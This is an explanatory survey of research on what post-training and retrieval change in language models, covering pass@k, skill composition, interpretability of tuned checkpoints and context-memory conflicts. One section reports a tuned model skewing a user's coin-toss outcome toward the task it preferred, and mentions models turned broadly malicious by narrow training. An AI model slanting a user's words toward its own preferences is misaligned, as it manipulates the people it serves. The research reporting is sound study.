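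An overall score can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 tries. During training, the model became able to solve a noticeable share of them, but it stopped solving an even larger number of other problems, so overall pass@256 did not improve. Some of the changes in both directions are due to luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

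*AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal statements of what a program must do. The starting model had already had supervised training on the task. With 256 tries per problem, it solved 85.7% of 300 problems, and the version trained further by reinforcement learning solved 96.3%. The further-trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed and missed only one that the starting model solved, a difference too large to be explained by luck. It also solved more problems with 8 tries than the starting model did with 256. Formal specifications are probably much rarer in pre-training text than school mathematics, so the later training may have had more to add.

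These results show that reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve with a realistic number of samples. But in most of the mathematics comparisons, far more of the improvement comes from solving the same problems more reliably than from solving new ones.

### Building new skills from old ones

Large models are trained on so much text that nobody can be sure a skill was missing from it. Some researchers therefore invent small tasks and control exactly what training a model gets on them. In 2025 Yuan and others first taught a model simple string operations without any combinations of them, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine them. The model learned to combine them, including in new cases. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses the same 24 operations and also reports large gains on combinations of different lengths.

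Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that mastering individual operations is often not enough for a model to combine them. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the first digit to the end, and the second adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu trained three small models on each operation separately until they made almost no mistakes, then used reinforcement learning on sequences of two to four operations. Other copies of the models were trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of such sequences before reinforcement learning. The table gives each model's success rate in a single try, before and after reinforcement learning.

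| Earlier training | Qwen3 (1.7B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | Qwen2.5 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Plus 100 sequences | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Plus 300 sequences | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Two of the models learned nothing from reinforcement learning when they had been trained only on the separate operations, because they never produced a complete correct answer and so never earned a reward. Gemma had also failed every test problem in 64 tries, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once. Those rare successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on. A pass@64 of zero on test problems can therefore miss successes that training later amplifies.

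*Select and Improve* (2026) describes much the same dependence. Reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from chains of two calculations to chains of three to five, but only if its earlier training had included some two-part chains. Without those chains, it didn't improve, even though it could do each calculation separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan's result. Qu's explanation is that reinforcement learning can make complete solutions common if the starting model sometimes produces them, but if the model has only the parts, improvement depends on whether it ever combines them by chance.

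In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe give the most detailed evidence that a model can build something new. They trained a small network from scratch to apply the rules of an invented grammar one at a time, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right single symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens to fit this limit. The pre-trained network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, with 1,024 tries at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 tries.

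The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step. The network trained with reinforcement learning had learned valid shortcuts that combined several rules into one, and it reused them across problems. A network trained to predict its own successful answers improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. This training taught the network to copy everything in a successful answer, including any mistakes that didn't affect the result. Reinforcement learning also compared successes with failures on the same problem, which made steps common in failures less likely.

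A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained language model with 4 billion parameters, to simplify logic circuits. The starting model had learned to remove one logic gate at a time and solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the length limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 tries each. It also applied one type of shortcut correctly in 7 of 9 cases, although it had never seen that shortcut demonstrated or needed it in training.

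Simply reweighting complete solutions that the starting model produced at a useful rate wouldn't give this result. But much of the novelty depends on the length limit. The starting model could already solve the shorter problems step by step, and might solve some of the longer ones with a higher limit. Many apparent gains in Yang's comparison also came from finishing within a limit. Abdulsalam and colleagues have better evidence of a new method, because they could see the new steps. In the invented grammar, the shortcuts appeared reliably only if pre-training had included runs of consecutive reductions. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps wasn't enough.

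Larger models can also learn to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, the smallest model averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after training on single problems, and the largest averaged 78%, compared with 58%. The skill therefore carried over to longer chains, but these averages do not show whether the base model could already have solved them if given many attempts.

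Reinforcement learning helped less in experiments where problems required a new kind of approach. In *OMEGA* (2025), it greatly improved separate mathematical skills, but the models usually failed to combine them, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results on coding tasks that models could hardly do before training. The trained models handled harder versions of the tasks and combined skills, but their accuracy also stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution. These failures occurred in particular models and training runs, so they don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

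### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

A model rewarded only for its final answer has nothing to learn from until it happens to succeed. This is a practical version of the zero-probability limit in the formula for the optimum. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove that, for a simplified class of models, the number of answers that must be scored can grow exponentially with answer length when the base model does little better than chance. Scoring each step avoids this. If a solution has 20 steps with ten options each, random guessing finds the one correct sequence about once in 10^20 tries, but checking each step as it is guessed takes at most 200 guesses. The proof covers only models in which just a final linear layer learns, so it is more useful for explaining the obstacle than for predicting how a large network will behave.

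Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on a real model in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct on a single AIME problem that it solved about 4% of the time. Rewarding the final answer raised the success rate to 10%. When another language model gave partial credit for five steps towards the solution, the success rate rose to 92%.

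Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond what pass@k reveals in the starting model. But by the pass@k test, the starting model could already solve the problem, since a 4% chance per try gives a more than 99% chance of at least one success in 128 tries. The experiment does show that the form of the reward can greatly affect learning, even when the model and the problem stay the same. However, the researchers chose the five steps in advance, so the reward contained information about the solution, and part of what the model learned may have come from the researchers.

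### What "already there" can mean

With enough samples, a model will produce almost any answer. If it solves a problem once in 100,000 tries, a test with 1,024 samples has about a 1% chance of including a solution, and a test with 300,000 has a 95% chance. The model is the same in both cases, so a claim that it "could already do it" is incomplete without the number of tries. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A program can do this for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but a person who needs the answer usually can't. For that person, raising the chance that a single try is right from 1% to 90% may matter more than anything else training could do.

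The controlled experiments have a different weakness. Researchers know what the models were trained on, but most of the models are small and the tasks are artificial. A network trained on only one invented grammar can't use methods from algebra or programming, as a large language model might. A trillion-parameter model may also combine skills in ways that a small one can't, although a skill that appears new may come from a few overlooked web pages in its training data. The Qwen3-4B experiment partly addresses this weakness.

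Pass@k also counts only correct answers, whatever method produced them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, recorded the structure of a model's solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 for 22. After reinforcement learning, the model reused familiar parts in arrangements it had not seen in training, which a count of correct answers wouldn't have shown. To tell whether the network also computes the written steps in a new way, researchers need evidence from inside it.

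People who say that an ability was "already there" may mean that the base model sometimes produced complete solutions, or only that it had the parts. The base model did sometimes produce complete solutions to the 29 GSM8K problems and to most of what Yue and colleagues tested. In the invented grammar, the evidence showed only that the network had the parts, because it had learned every rule and still failed on the hardest problems in 1,024 tries. A child who can multiply single digits and add has all the parts of long multiplication, but we would still say that the child learned something by working out how to combine them.

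## Looking for changed mechanisms inside the network

Anyone with a model's weights can look inside the network for changes that don't show in its answers. Researchers usually run the same text through two checkpoints (saved versions) of one model, such as the base model and its tuned version, and compare what happens at each step.

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer the token has an activation, a list of a thousand or more numbers that holds what the network has computed about it so far. Attention heads copy information from one token's activation to another's, and neurons add to each token's activation separately. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. If a network has a direction for toxicity, for example, the activations for an insult will lie further along it than those for a weather report.

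### Probes, patching and feature dictionaries

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one for truth, a researcher records the activations on true and false statements and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. If a probe built on the base model also works on the tuned model, the two models represent truth in a similar way. But a probe shows only that the activations contain this information, which the network may never use. To test whether the network uses it, researchers can add the direction to the activations, a method called steering, and see whether the output changes.

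Patching means copying an activation from one run into another. Suppose a model rates "The city of Paris is in France" as true and "The city of Seattle is in France" as false. If copying one activation from the Paris run into the Seattle run flips the answer to "true", that activation carried the relevant information. Researchers can also patch between checkpoints to see whether one network can use what the other has computed. Patching tests only the activations researchers copy, so it can miss changes elsewhere.

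A feature dictionary requires less knowledge of what to look for. To build one, a program learns thousands of directions, called features, such that each activation is roughly the sum of a few of them. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two checkpoints, giving each feature one direction in the base model and another in the tuned model. If a feature has no direction in the base model, tuning may have created it. But the dictionary is an approximation and can be wrong.

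### A circuit that tuning strengthened

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how the base model Llama-7B keeps track of objects. They gave it a description of what was in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". The model named the right object 66% of the time. They used patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads that reached the same accuracy on its own. Some of these heads find the position of the right object in the text, others pass that position on, and a last group retrieves the object there.

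Prakash and colleagues then looked at three models tuned from Llama-7B. Vicuna, tuned on conversations shared by users, scored 67%, and two models tuned on arithmetic scored 82%. With only the original 72 heads left working normally, Vicuna scored 65% and the arithmetic models 73% and 72%. The heads also did the same jobs as before tuning. When they copied the output of an arithmetic model's object-fetching heads into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to match the arithmetic model's. They conclude that tuning enhanced an existing mechanism.

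This is good evidence that the method stayed the same, but the 72 heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points of improvement. The full circuits in the arithmetic models had 175 heads, including most of the original ones, so tuning seems to have added more heads to the same method. Prakash and colleagues note that they studied one task and three tuned models. All three models also learned from example text, so the result isn't direct evidence about training on human preferences.

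### Toxic text in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, came closer to human feedback by using DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019. For each training pair, programs generated an ordinary and a toxic continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and no person rated them. Training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

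Lee and colleagues first used a probe to find neurons in the original model that push its output towards toxic words. DPO barely changed the weights of these neurons or any other part of the network. The cosine similarity between each part of the tuned network and the original was above 0.99, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. But the toxic neurons were less active, because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations away from those that trigger these neurons. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing an ability instead of removing it, and report that the suppressed behaviour could still be recovered.

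Small changes to the weights can therefore have a large effect on the output. GPT-2 medium has about 98,000 neurons. If each moved the activations by one ten-thousandth of a unit in the same direction, the total shift would be nearly ten units. Tuning cut the toxicity score by more than half, but someone who compared only the weights might conclude that it had done almost nothing.

The account of the toxic neurons was incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activity after DPO, changing nothing else. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Most of the effect came from small shifts spread over all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts moved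 the output away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, for a net reduction.

When Yang and colleagues set the neurons that had moved away from toxicity to their post-DPO activity levels, toxicity fell about as much as it had with DPO, and further in two of the models. These neurons therefore account for the effect, but they make up about half of all the neurons, so the result describes the change more than it explains it. The neurons' output weights had hardly changed in any of the four models, which supports Lee and colleagues' broader point that the old components remain.

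### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

Tuning can leave one mechanism in a model unchanged and replace another. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined four mechanisms, mainly in versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion).

For factual knowledge, Du and colleagues patched activations between true and false statements like the ones about Paris and Seattle, and mapped which layers and tokens mattered. The maps for base and tuned Llama had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998, though these are slightly inflated because the researchers had set the weaker half of each map's range to zero. Patching between the checkpoints showed a difference that wasn't visible in the maps. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Tuning had apparently kept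 the old representations of facts usable while adding others that the base model couldn't use.

Tuning hardly changed the direction for truth. On each of six sets of statements, a probe built on base Llama and one built on the tuned model differed by less than 4 points in accuracy on the tuned model's activations. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model's activations also flipped the tuned model's true-or-false answers as effectively as adding its own direction.

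In contrast, Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction. Adding the tuned model's own refusal direction made it refuse all 100 harmless requests, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. The change may depend on the kind of tuning, because in a separate version of Llama that had only instruction tuning, the base model's direction still produced refusals to 85 of the 100 requests.

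To investigate why tuned models are overconfident, Du and colleagues looked at "entropy neurons", which make a model's output probabilities more or less concentrated without changing how the tokens rank. They found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, in the base and tuned models, so they left the cause open.

### Features found only in chat models

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for new features by training crosscoders on the middle layer of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model before and after chat tuning. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were not specific to it.

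The standard crosscoder had made features look new in the chat model when they were not, for two reasons. It penalizes the length of each direction, so if a feature matters less in the base model, training can shrink its direction there to zero even though the base model still uses it. It can also represent a shared concept as a single feature in the chat model but as a combination of other features in the base model. Minder and colleagues largely fixed both problems by limiting how many features could be active at once and dropping the penalty on length.

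The features that remained were easier to interpret. Some responded to harmful requests, and others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model itself. One feature was more than three times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?" About 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation.

Those tokens make it hard to compare base and tuned models fairly. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, a 2026 paper, a small base version of Qwen3 produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, so it received plain prompts while the tuned model received chat-formatted ones. On questions about the model's own nature, words related to "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the tuned model's answers and fewer than 9% of the base model's. The paper notes that some of this difference may come from the format.

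Minder and colleagues tested whether their features mattered by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap between this output and the chat model's normal output, and 78% of the gap near the start of an answer. The gap was more than three times as large there as over the whole answer, which agrees with earlier evidence that tuned and base models differ most in their opening words. But over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to capture closed slightly more of the gap than its features did, so the dictionary missed at least as much of what tuning had changed as it captured.

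Marks and colleagues, who hold that tuning refines a character the base model could already simulate, note that under 1% of the features in this experiment were specific to the chat model. But this percentage counts features without measuring their influence, and a few features can control a lot of behaviour. Crosscoders also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones learned during tuning, which would lead researchers to overcount the inherited ones.

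### Rebuilding a tuned model, and a circuit the base model lacks

Another way to measure what tuning added is to try to reproduce the tuned model's performance by steering the base model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) does this for reasoning models, using directions taken from the base model's own activations. For models trained by reinforcement learning, steering on about 5% to 12% of the tokens closed roughly 76% of the performance gap between the base and tuned models. Steering closed much less of the gap for models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, which agrees with the finding that such imitation lets a model solve more new problems. But the tuned model helped decide when to steer, so the base model did not reach these scores alone.

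The best evidence of a new mechanism comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Researchers added the direction for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The base version of Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, said it did in about 40% of these trials, but also in 42% of trials with nothing injected, so its answers didn't indicate whether a concept had been injected. The tuned version, at a moderate strength of injection, reported a thought in 11% of trials and never reported one when nothing had been injected.

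The researchers found a two-stage circuit in the tuned model. Some features respond to a disturbance in the activations and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". The paper reports that base models lack this circuit.

The researchers could locate the stage of training responsible in Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, because its developers publish its checkpoints. The rate of detections minus the rate of false reports was −11.5 points after instruction tuning and +9.8 after DPO. The researchers then trained the instruction-tuned checkpoint again in several ways on 5,000 preference pairs.

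| Further training | Detections minus false reports |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Predicting the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Predicting the preferred answers, with a KL penalty | −15.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

DPO applied directly to the base model also worked (+8.4), and the effect didn't depend on any particular subject in the training data. Learning from the contrast between a better and a worse answer therefore had an effect that learning to predict the better answer did not. This is hard to reconcile with the view that tuning only strengthens or weakens existing behaviour.

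The effect is modest, and the base model may already have had parts of the circuit. Perhaps it detected the disturbance and lacked only a connection between that detection and its answer. Still, these models are among the larger ones in this kind of research, which mostly uses open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer because outsiders can't inspect the weights of the strongest models. The strongest models have had far more post-training, so results from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma may understate how much tuning changes them.

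### Selecting an assistant from many characters

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) turns Marks and colleagues' persona selection view into a testable question about how much of a tuned model's behaviour researchers can understand by studying its base model.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a direction that separates the default Assistant from other characters, and finds that a model can drift along it during some natural conversations. Marks and colleagues add that the same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. They also cite work on GPT-4o models that became broadly malicious after narrow training. One feature controlled much of this behaviour, and it was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text.

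*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from early pre-training checkpoints and found that they still steered the fully tuned model. It concludes that post-training "only tunes [the] volume" of these traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion work as well on base models as on tuned ones, although tuning rearranges the representations.

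These results show that tuned models reuse much of what they learned in pre-training, but almost any account of tuning would predict that. They are weaker evidence that tuning added nothing else, because a researcher who starts with directions from the base model can only find which of them remain after tuning. This method would miss any trait that first appeared during tuning.

Marks and colleagues also argue that reuse is likely because post-training consists almost entirely of conversations and rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person might plausibly show. Adapting a simulated person is an easier way to produce this behaviour than building new machinery. They concede that a large increase in post-training could make the theory less accurate, since networks can learn to pursue goals without characters to imitate, as those that mastered chess and Go from scratch did. They hadn't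 noticed the theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the theory is already an incomplete model of how AI behaves.

Outside a conversation, a tuned model can still behave much like a base model. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it treated them as part of a computer file and went on to write the file's technical settings. GPT-3 had handled the request about the moon landing similarly.

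Another experiment is harder to explain as pure prediction. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads would lead to a probability question of a kind the Assistant tends to choose, and tails to a seriously harmful task. The text stopped just before the user gave the result, so the model was completing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the tuned model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

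One explanation is that the Assistant's preferences have spread to everything the model writes. Another is that the model has learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. A more radical explanation is that the network has acquired preferences of its own and only plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which explanation is right, but they conclude that it counts against treating tuned models as purely predictive.

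### Whether it is still a predictor

If the persona selection view is right, and a tuned model nearly always plays one character, its mechanism could be much the same as the base model's. It would work out what the Assistant would write next with the same machinery the base model used to work out what a journalist or a novelist's hero would write. In that sense, it would still be fair to call the tuned model a predictor.

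After training on human feedback, the model would have a different target. A novelist can't wrongly predict what an invented character will say next, and the Assistant is mostly like such a character, because there is usually no independent record of what it would have said. The model that writes the Assistant's lines is therefore better described as a policy that uses a predictor's mechanisms.

The coin toss is another reason to avoid the plain label, because no character decides how a fair coin lands. A pure predictor would give "heads" a probability of about 50%, but the tuned model's probability was far from that.

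## Testing what retrieved documents change

In most chatbots, retrieval adds documents to the model's input without changing its weights. Other systems incorporate the documents later, in the network's layers or its output probabilities. Whether retrieval changes what the model does depends partly on the design.

### Documents in the input

In Lewis and colleagues' 2020 system, the network never received all the retrieved passages together. It ran separately on the question with each passage, and the system averaged the results, giving more weight to passages that matched the question better:

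p(answer | question) = Σ p(document | question) × p(answer | question, document)

To calculate the probability of an answer, the system multiplies the network's probability with each retrieved document by that document's weight, which is higher for better matches, and adds the results. Suppose someone asks which country is south of Rwanda, and the search finds two documents with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The network gives "Burundi" a probability of 0.9 with the first document and 0.1 with the second. The system's probability for "Burundi" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

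This version, RAG-Sequence, assumes that a single document accounts for the whole answer. RAG-Token, a variant, averages over the documents again at every token, so it can combine facts from several of them. If an answer has two tokens, and both have a probability of 0.9 with one document and 0.1 with the other, RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.57 and RAG-Token gives it 0.44.

Lewis and colleagues trained the system using this formula, but after training its weights stayed fixed regardless of which documents were in the store. An ordinary chatbot with search puts several passages into one long input instead of taking the average.

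### Documents in the output probabilities

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, left the model alone and mixed retrieved text into its output. They ran a trained language model once over a large collection of text. At each position they stored the network's activation together with the token that came next. When the model processes a new text, the system finds the stored activations closest to the current one and turns their next tokens into probabilities, with closer matches counting for more. It then mixes these with the model's own probabilities:

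p(token) = λ × p(token | store) + (1 − λ) × p(token | model)

If the store gives a token a probability of 0.8, the model gives it 0.02, and the store's weight λ is 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.215. Even if the model gave the token a probability of zero, the mixture would still give it 0.20. The retrieved text never passes through the network, so the network can't reduce its effect.

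This design, kNN-LM (for "k nearest neighbours"), lowered perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59. Training on about 3 billion tokens instead lowered it to 15.17. Adding a store of the 3 billion tokens to the model trained on 100 million, without changing its weights, lowered it to 13.73. For a model of this size (247 million parameters), looking text up improved prediction more than training on it did.

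### Documents in the layers

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a model that uses retrieved documents in its internal computation. RETRO splits its text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it finds similar passages, along with the text that followed them, in a store of up to 1.75 trillion tokens. A small second network encodes these passages, and an extra attention step in every third layer, starting from the sixth, lets the model use them when predicting the next chunk.

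Borgeaud and colleagues reported that RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, with 25 times fewer parameters. They also converted ordinary models to use retrieval by freezing the old weights and training only the new parts, which made up less than 10% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model. With retrieval switched off, a converted model produced exactly the same output as the original.

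Some of RETRO's gains come from test text that is also in the retrieval store. On the Wikipedia test, perplexity fell from 22.96 without retrieval to 3.92 with the largest store, and Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of that drop to overlaps their filters missed. But they concluded that RETRO did more than copy, because retrieval still improved its predictions on passages that shared at most eight consecutive tokens with the retrieved text.

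Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, disagreed after rebuilding a version of RETRO with about 425 million parameters. Retrieval lowered its prediction loss by 11% overall, by 42% on computer code and by 3% on Wikipedia. For each token, they counted how many consecutive tokens, ending with that one, also appeared in a retrieved passage. When the count was five, the loss was 6% of the loss on tokens with no match. On tokens with no match, retrieval made the predictions slightly worse on balance. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) also finds that RETRO's gain tracks shared words more closely than similarity of meaning.

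Norlund and colleagues used about 2.5% as much data as the original RETRO, so the full-sized model may have learned to do more with its documents. A matching token also isn't always a trivial copy. If the model answers a question using a passage that places Burundi south of Rwanda, "Burundi" counts as a match. Long runs of matching tokens are better evidence of plain copying than single words.

| Design | Weights | Computation | What a new document changes |
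|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the prompt | Unchanged | Unchanged | The input |
| RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token | Trained once, then fixed | The same network runs once per document, and the system averages the results | The input and the average |
| kNN-LM | Unchanged | Unchanged in the network, with a lookup and a mixture afterwards | The output probabilities |
| RETRO | New weights, trained once and then fixed | New attention steps inside the network | The activations |

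### When a document contradicts the model's memory

A right answer may come from the model's weights rather than a retrieved document, so researchers can compare accuracy with and without documents. On one set of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model without retrieval got 30.4% right, and a RETRO model of similar size, which uses retrieval, got 45.5%. But these averages don't show where any one answer came from. A better test is to give the model a document that contradicts the information stored in its weights.

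*That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes this test and applies it to programming. The researcher asks a question without any document and records the answer. The researcher then adds a document that contradicts this answer, asks again, and checks whether the new answer matches the old one, the document or neither. For example, if a model answers that Burundi is south of Rwanda, the added document might name Kenya instead. If the model then answers "Kenya", that answer almost certainly came from the document.

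Lewis and colleagues ran a similar test with real documents. They listed 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia in the store, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders, and with a 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the copies swapped, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. The weights were the same throughout, so the change in answers came from the store.

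Tests with artificial documents have produced very different results, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of them. In 2021, Longpre and others replaced the correct name in a passage with another, and the model still gave its remembered answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and others used fluent passages that contradicted the models' memory, and the models followed the passages 96% of the time. In 2022, Chen and others supplied 50 to 100 passages per question, and fewer than 3.6% of the answers came from memory.

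Part of this difference comes from how researchers create the conflict. A passage in which "Kenya" replaces "Burundi" may still mention the city of Bujumbura and Lake Tanganyika, so an answer of "Burundi" could come from the rest of the passage rather than from the weights. A swapped name can also look like an error. The 47% may therefore overstate how much the model relied on its memory. A passage written from scratch to support the false answer avoids these problems, but it may be more consistent and one-sided than the pages a search engine returns. Searches often return documents that contradict each other. Augenstein and others reported in 2024 that models tend to follow a single document, but favour whatever agrees with their memory when several sources conflict.

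A more recent result shows that a capable model can still follow a false document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Sun and others, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for knowledge in its weights, but only 33.7% when the input included a plausible document that contradicted that knowledge. The paper attributes the drop to a mismatch between the task and the document. Following a false document is a fault when someone asks for a fact about the world, but not when they ask what the document says, as with a contract.

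Retrieved documents can also have less effect where they should be most useful. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes tests of how far a document shifts a model's answer. Documents had less effect on answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted a document's effect better than how well known the fact was. One might expect the opposite, because training text contains several answers to such questions, which should leave the model less certain of any one of them.

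An answer that changes when a document is added may also reflect instability in the model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes that models sometimes answer the same question differently when it is reworded, even with no document involved. A careful researcher therefore also repeats the question without a document and with an irrelevant one of similar length, to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for the document's effect.

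### Copying and recall inside the network

Conflict tests compare a model's answers. To find out how a document changes those answers, researchers study the model's attention heads. The best-known heads that copy text are induction heads, which Olsson and others described in 2022. If "Bujumbura" came after "capital" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Bujumbura" more likely after the next "capital". Researchers later hid a sentence in a long text, asked the model about it, and found a small set of "retrieval heads" that copied the relevant words. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) argues that this set changes as the model generates its answer.

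*HeadMem* (2026) measures how much models depend on such heads. Switching off 16 retrieval heads, out of 1,024 heads in a version of Llama, lowered its score from 82.5 to 54.4 on 20 long test inputs. Switching off 64 retrieval heads lowered it to 7.1, while switching off random sets of 64 heads left a median score of 48.2. A version of Qwen2.5 also lost much more when its 16 retrieval heads were switched off than when random heads were.

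The heads match tokens in the question to tokens in the text, so they miss evidence that shares no tokens with the question. If someone asks about a doctor's fee and the passage mentions only what "the physician charged", the heads may not find it. RETRO's gains also depended heavily on matching words, although its attention steps work differently.

Yu and others suggested in 2023 that some attention heads promote the document's answer and others promote the answer the model remembers. But according to *Memory vs. Context?*, Li and others found in 2025 that heads can switch between these roles when the conflict between the document and the model's memory becomes slightly stronger or weaker. Altering one head may therefore not reliably push a model towards either source, and the effect of altering several heads isn't simply the sum of their separate effects.

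Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, used steering to switch models between copying and recall. Across three model architectures, they could easily trigger copying from different places in the input, but restoring recall was harder and depended mainly on altering the activations at the tokens that named the answer. They changed no weights, so the models must already have been able to do both. A document in the prompt seems to shift the balance between mechanisms the network already has.

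### Whether the answer depends on the citation

Many systems that retrieve documents also cite them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. Suppose a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, and then cites a page that agrees. The citation is correct but not faithful, and Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. It may still serve a reader who only wants to check the fact, but it would mislead someone who wants to know where the answer came from, or who assumes that correcting the page would correct the answer.

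Some systems generate an answer and then look for documents to support it, so their citations are unfaithful by design. Wallat and colleagues tested a more promising system, Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. It receives the documents before answering and adds the citations itself. The researchers gave it real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each, and picked out short phrases in its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", for which it had cited a passage. They then added each phrase to a different document and asked the question again.

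When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was a random one, 57% if the model had rated it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. A bare phrase at the end of a document doesn't support any claim, so the model seems to have cited these documents because the words matched.

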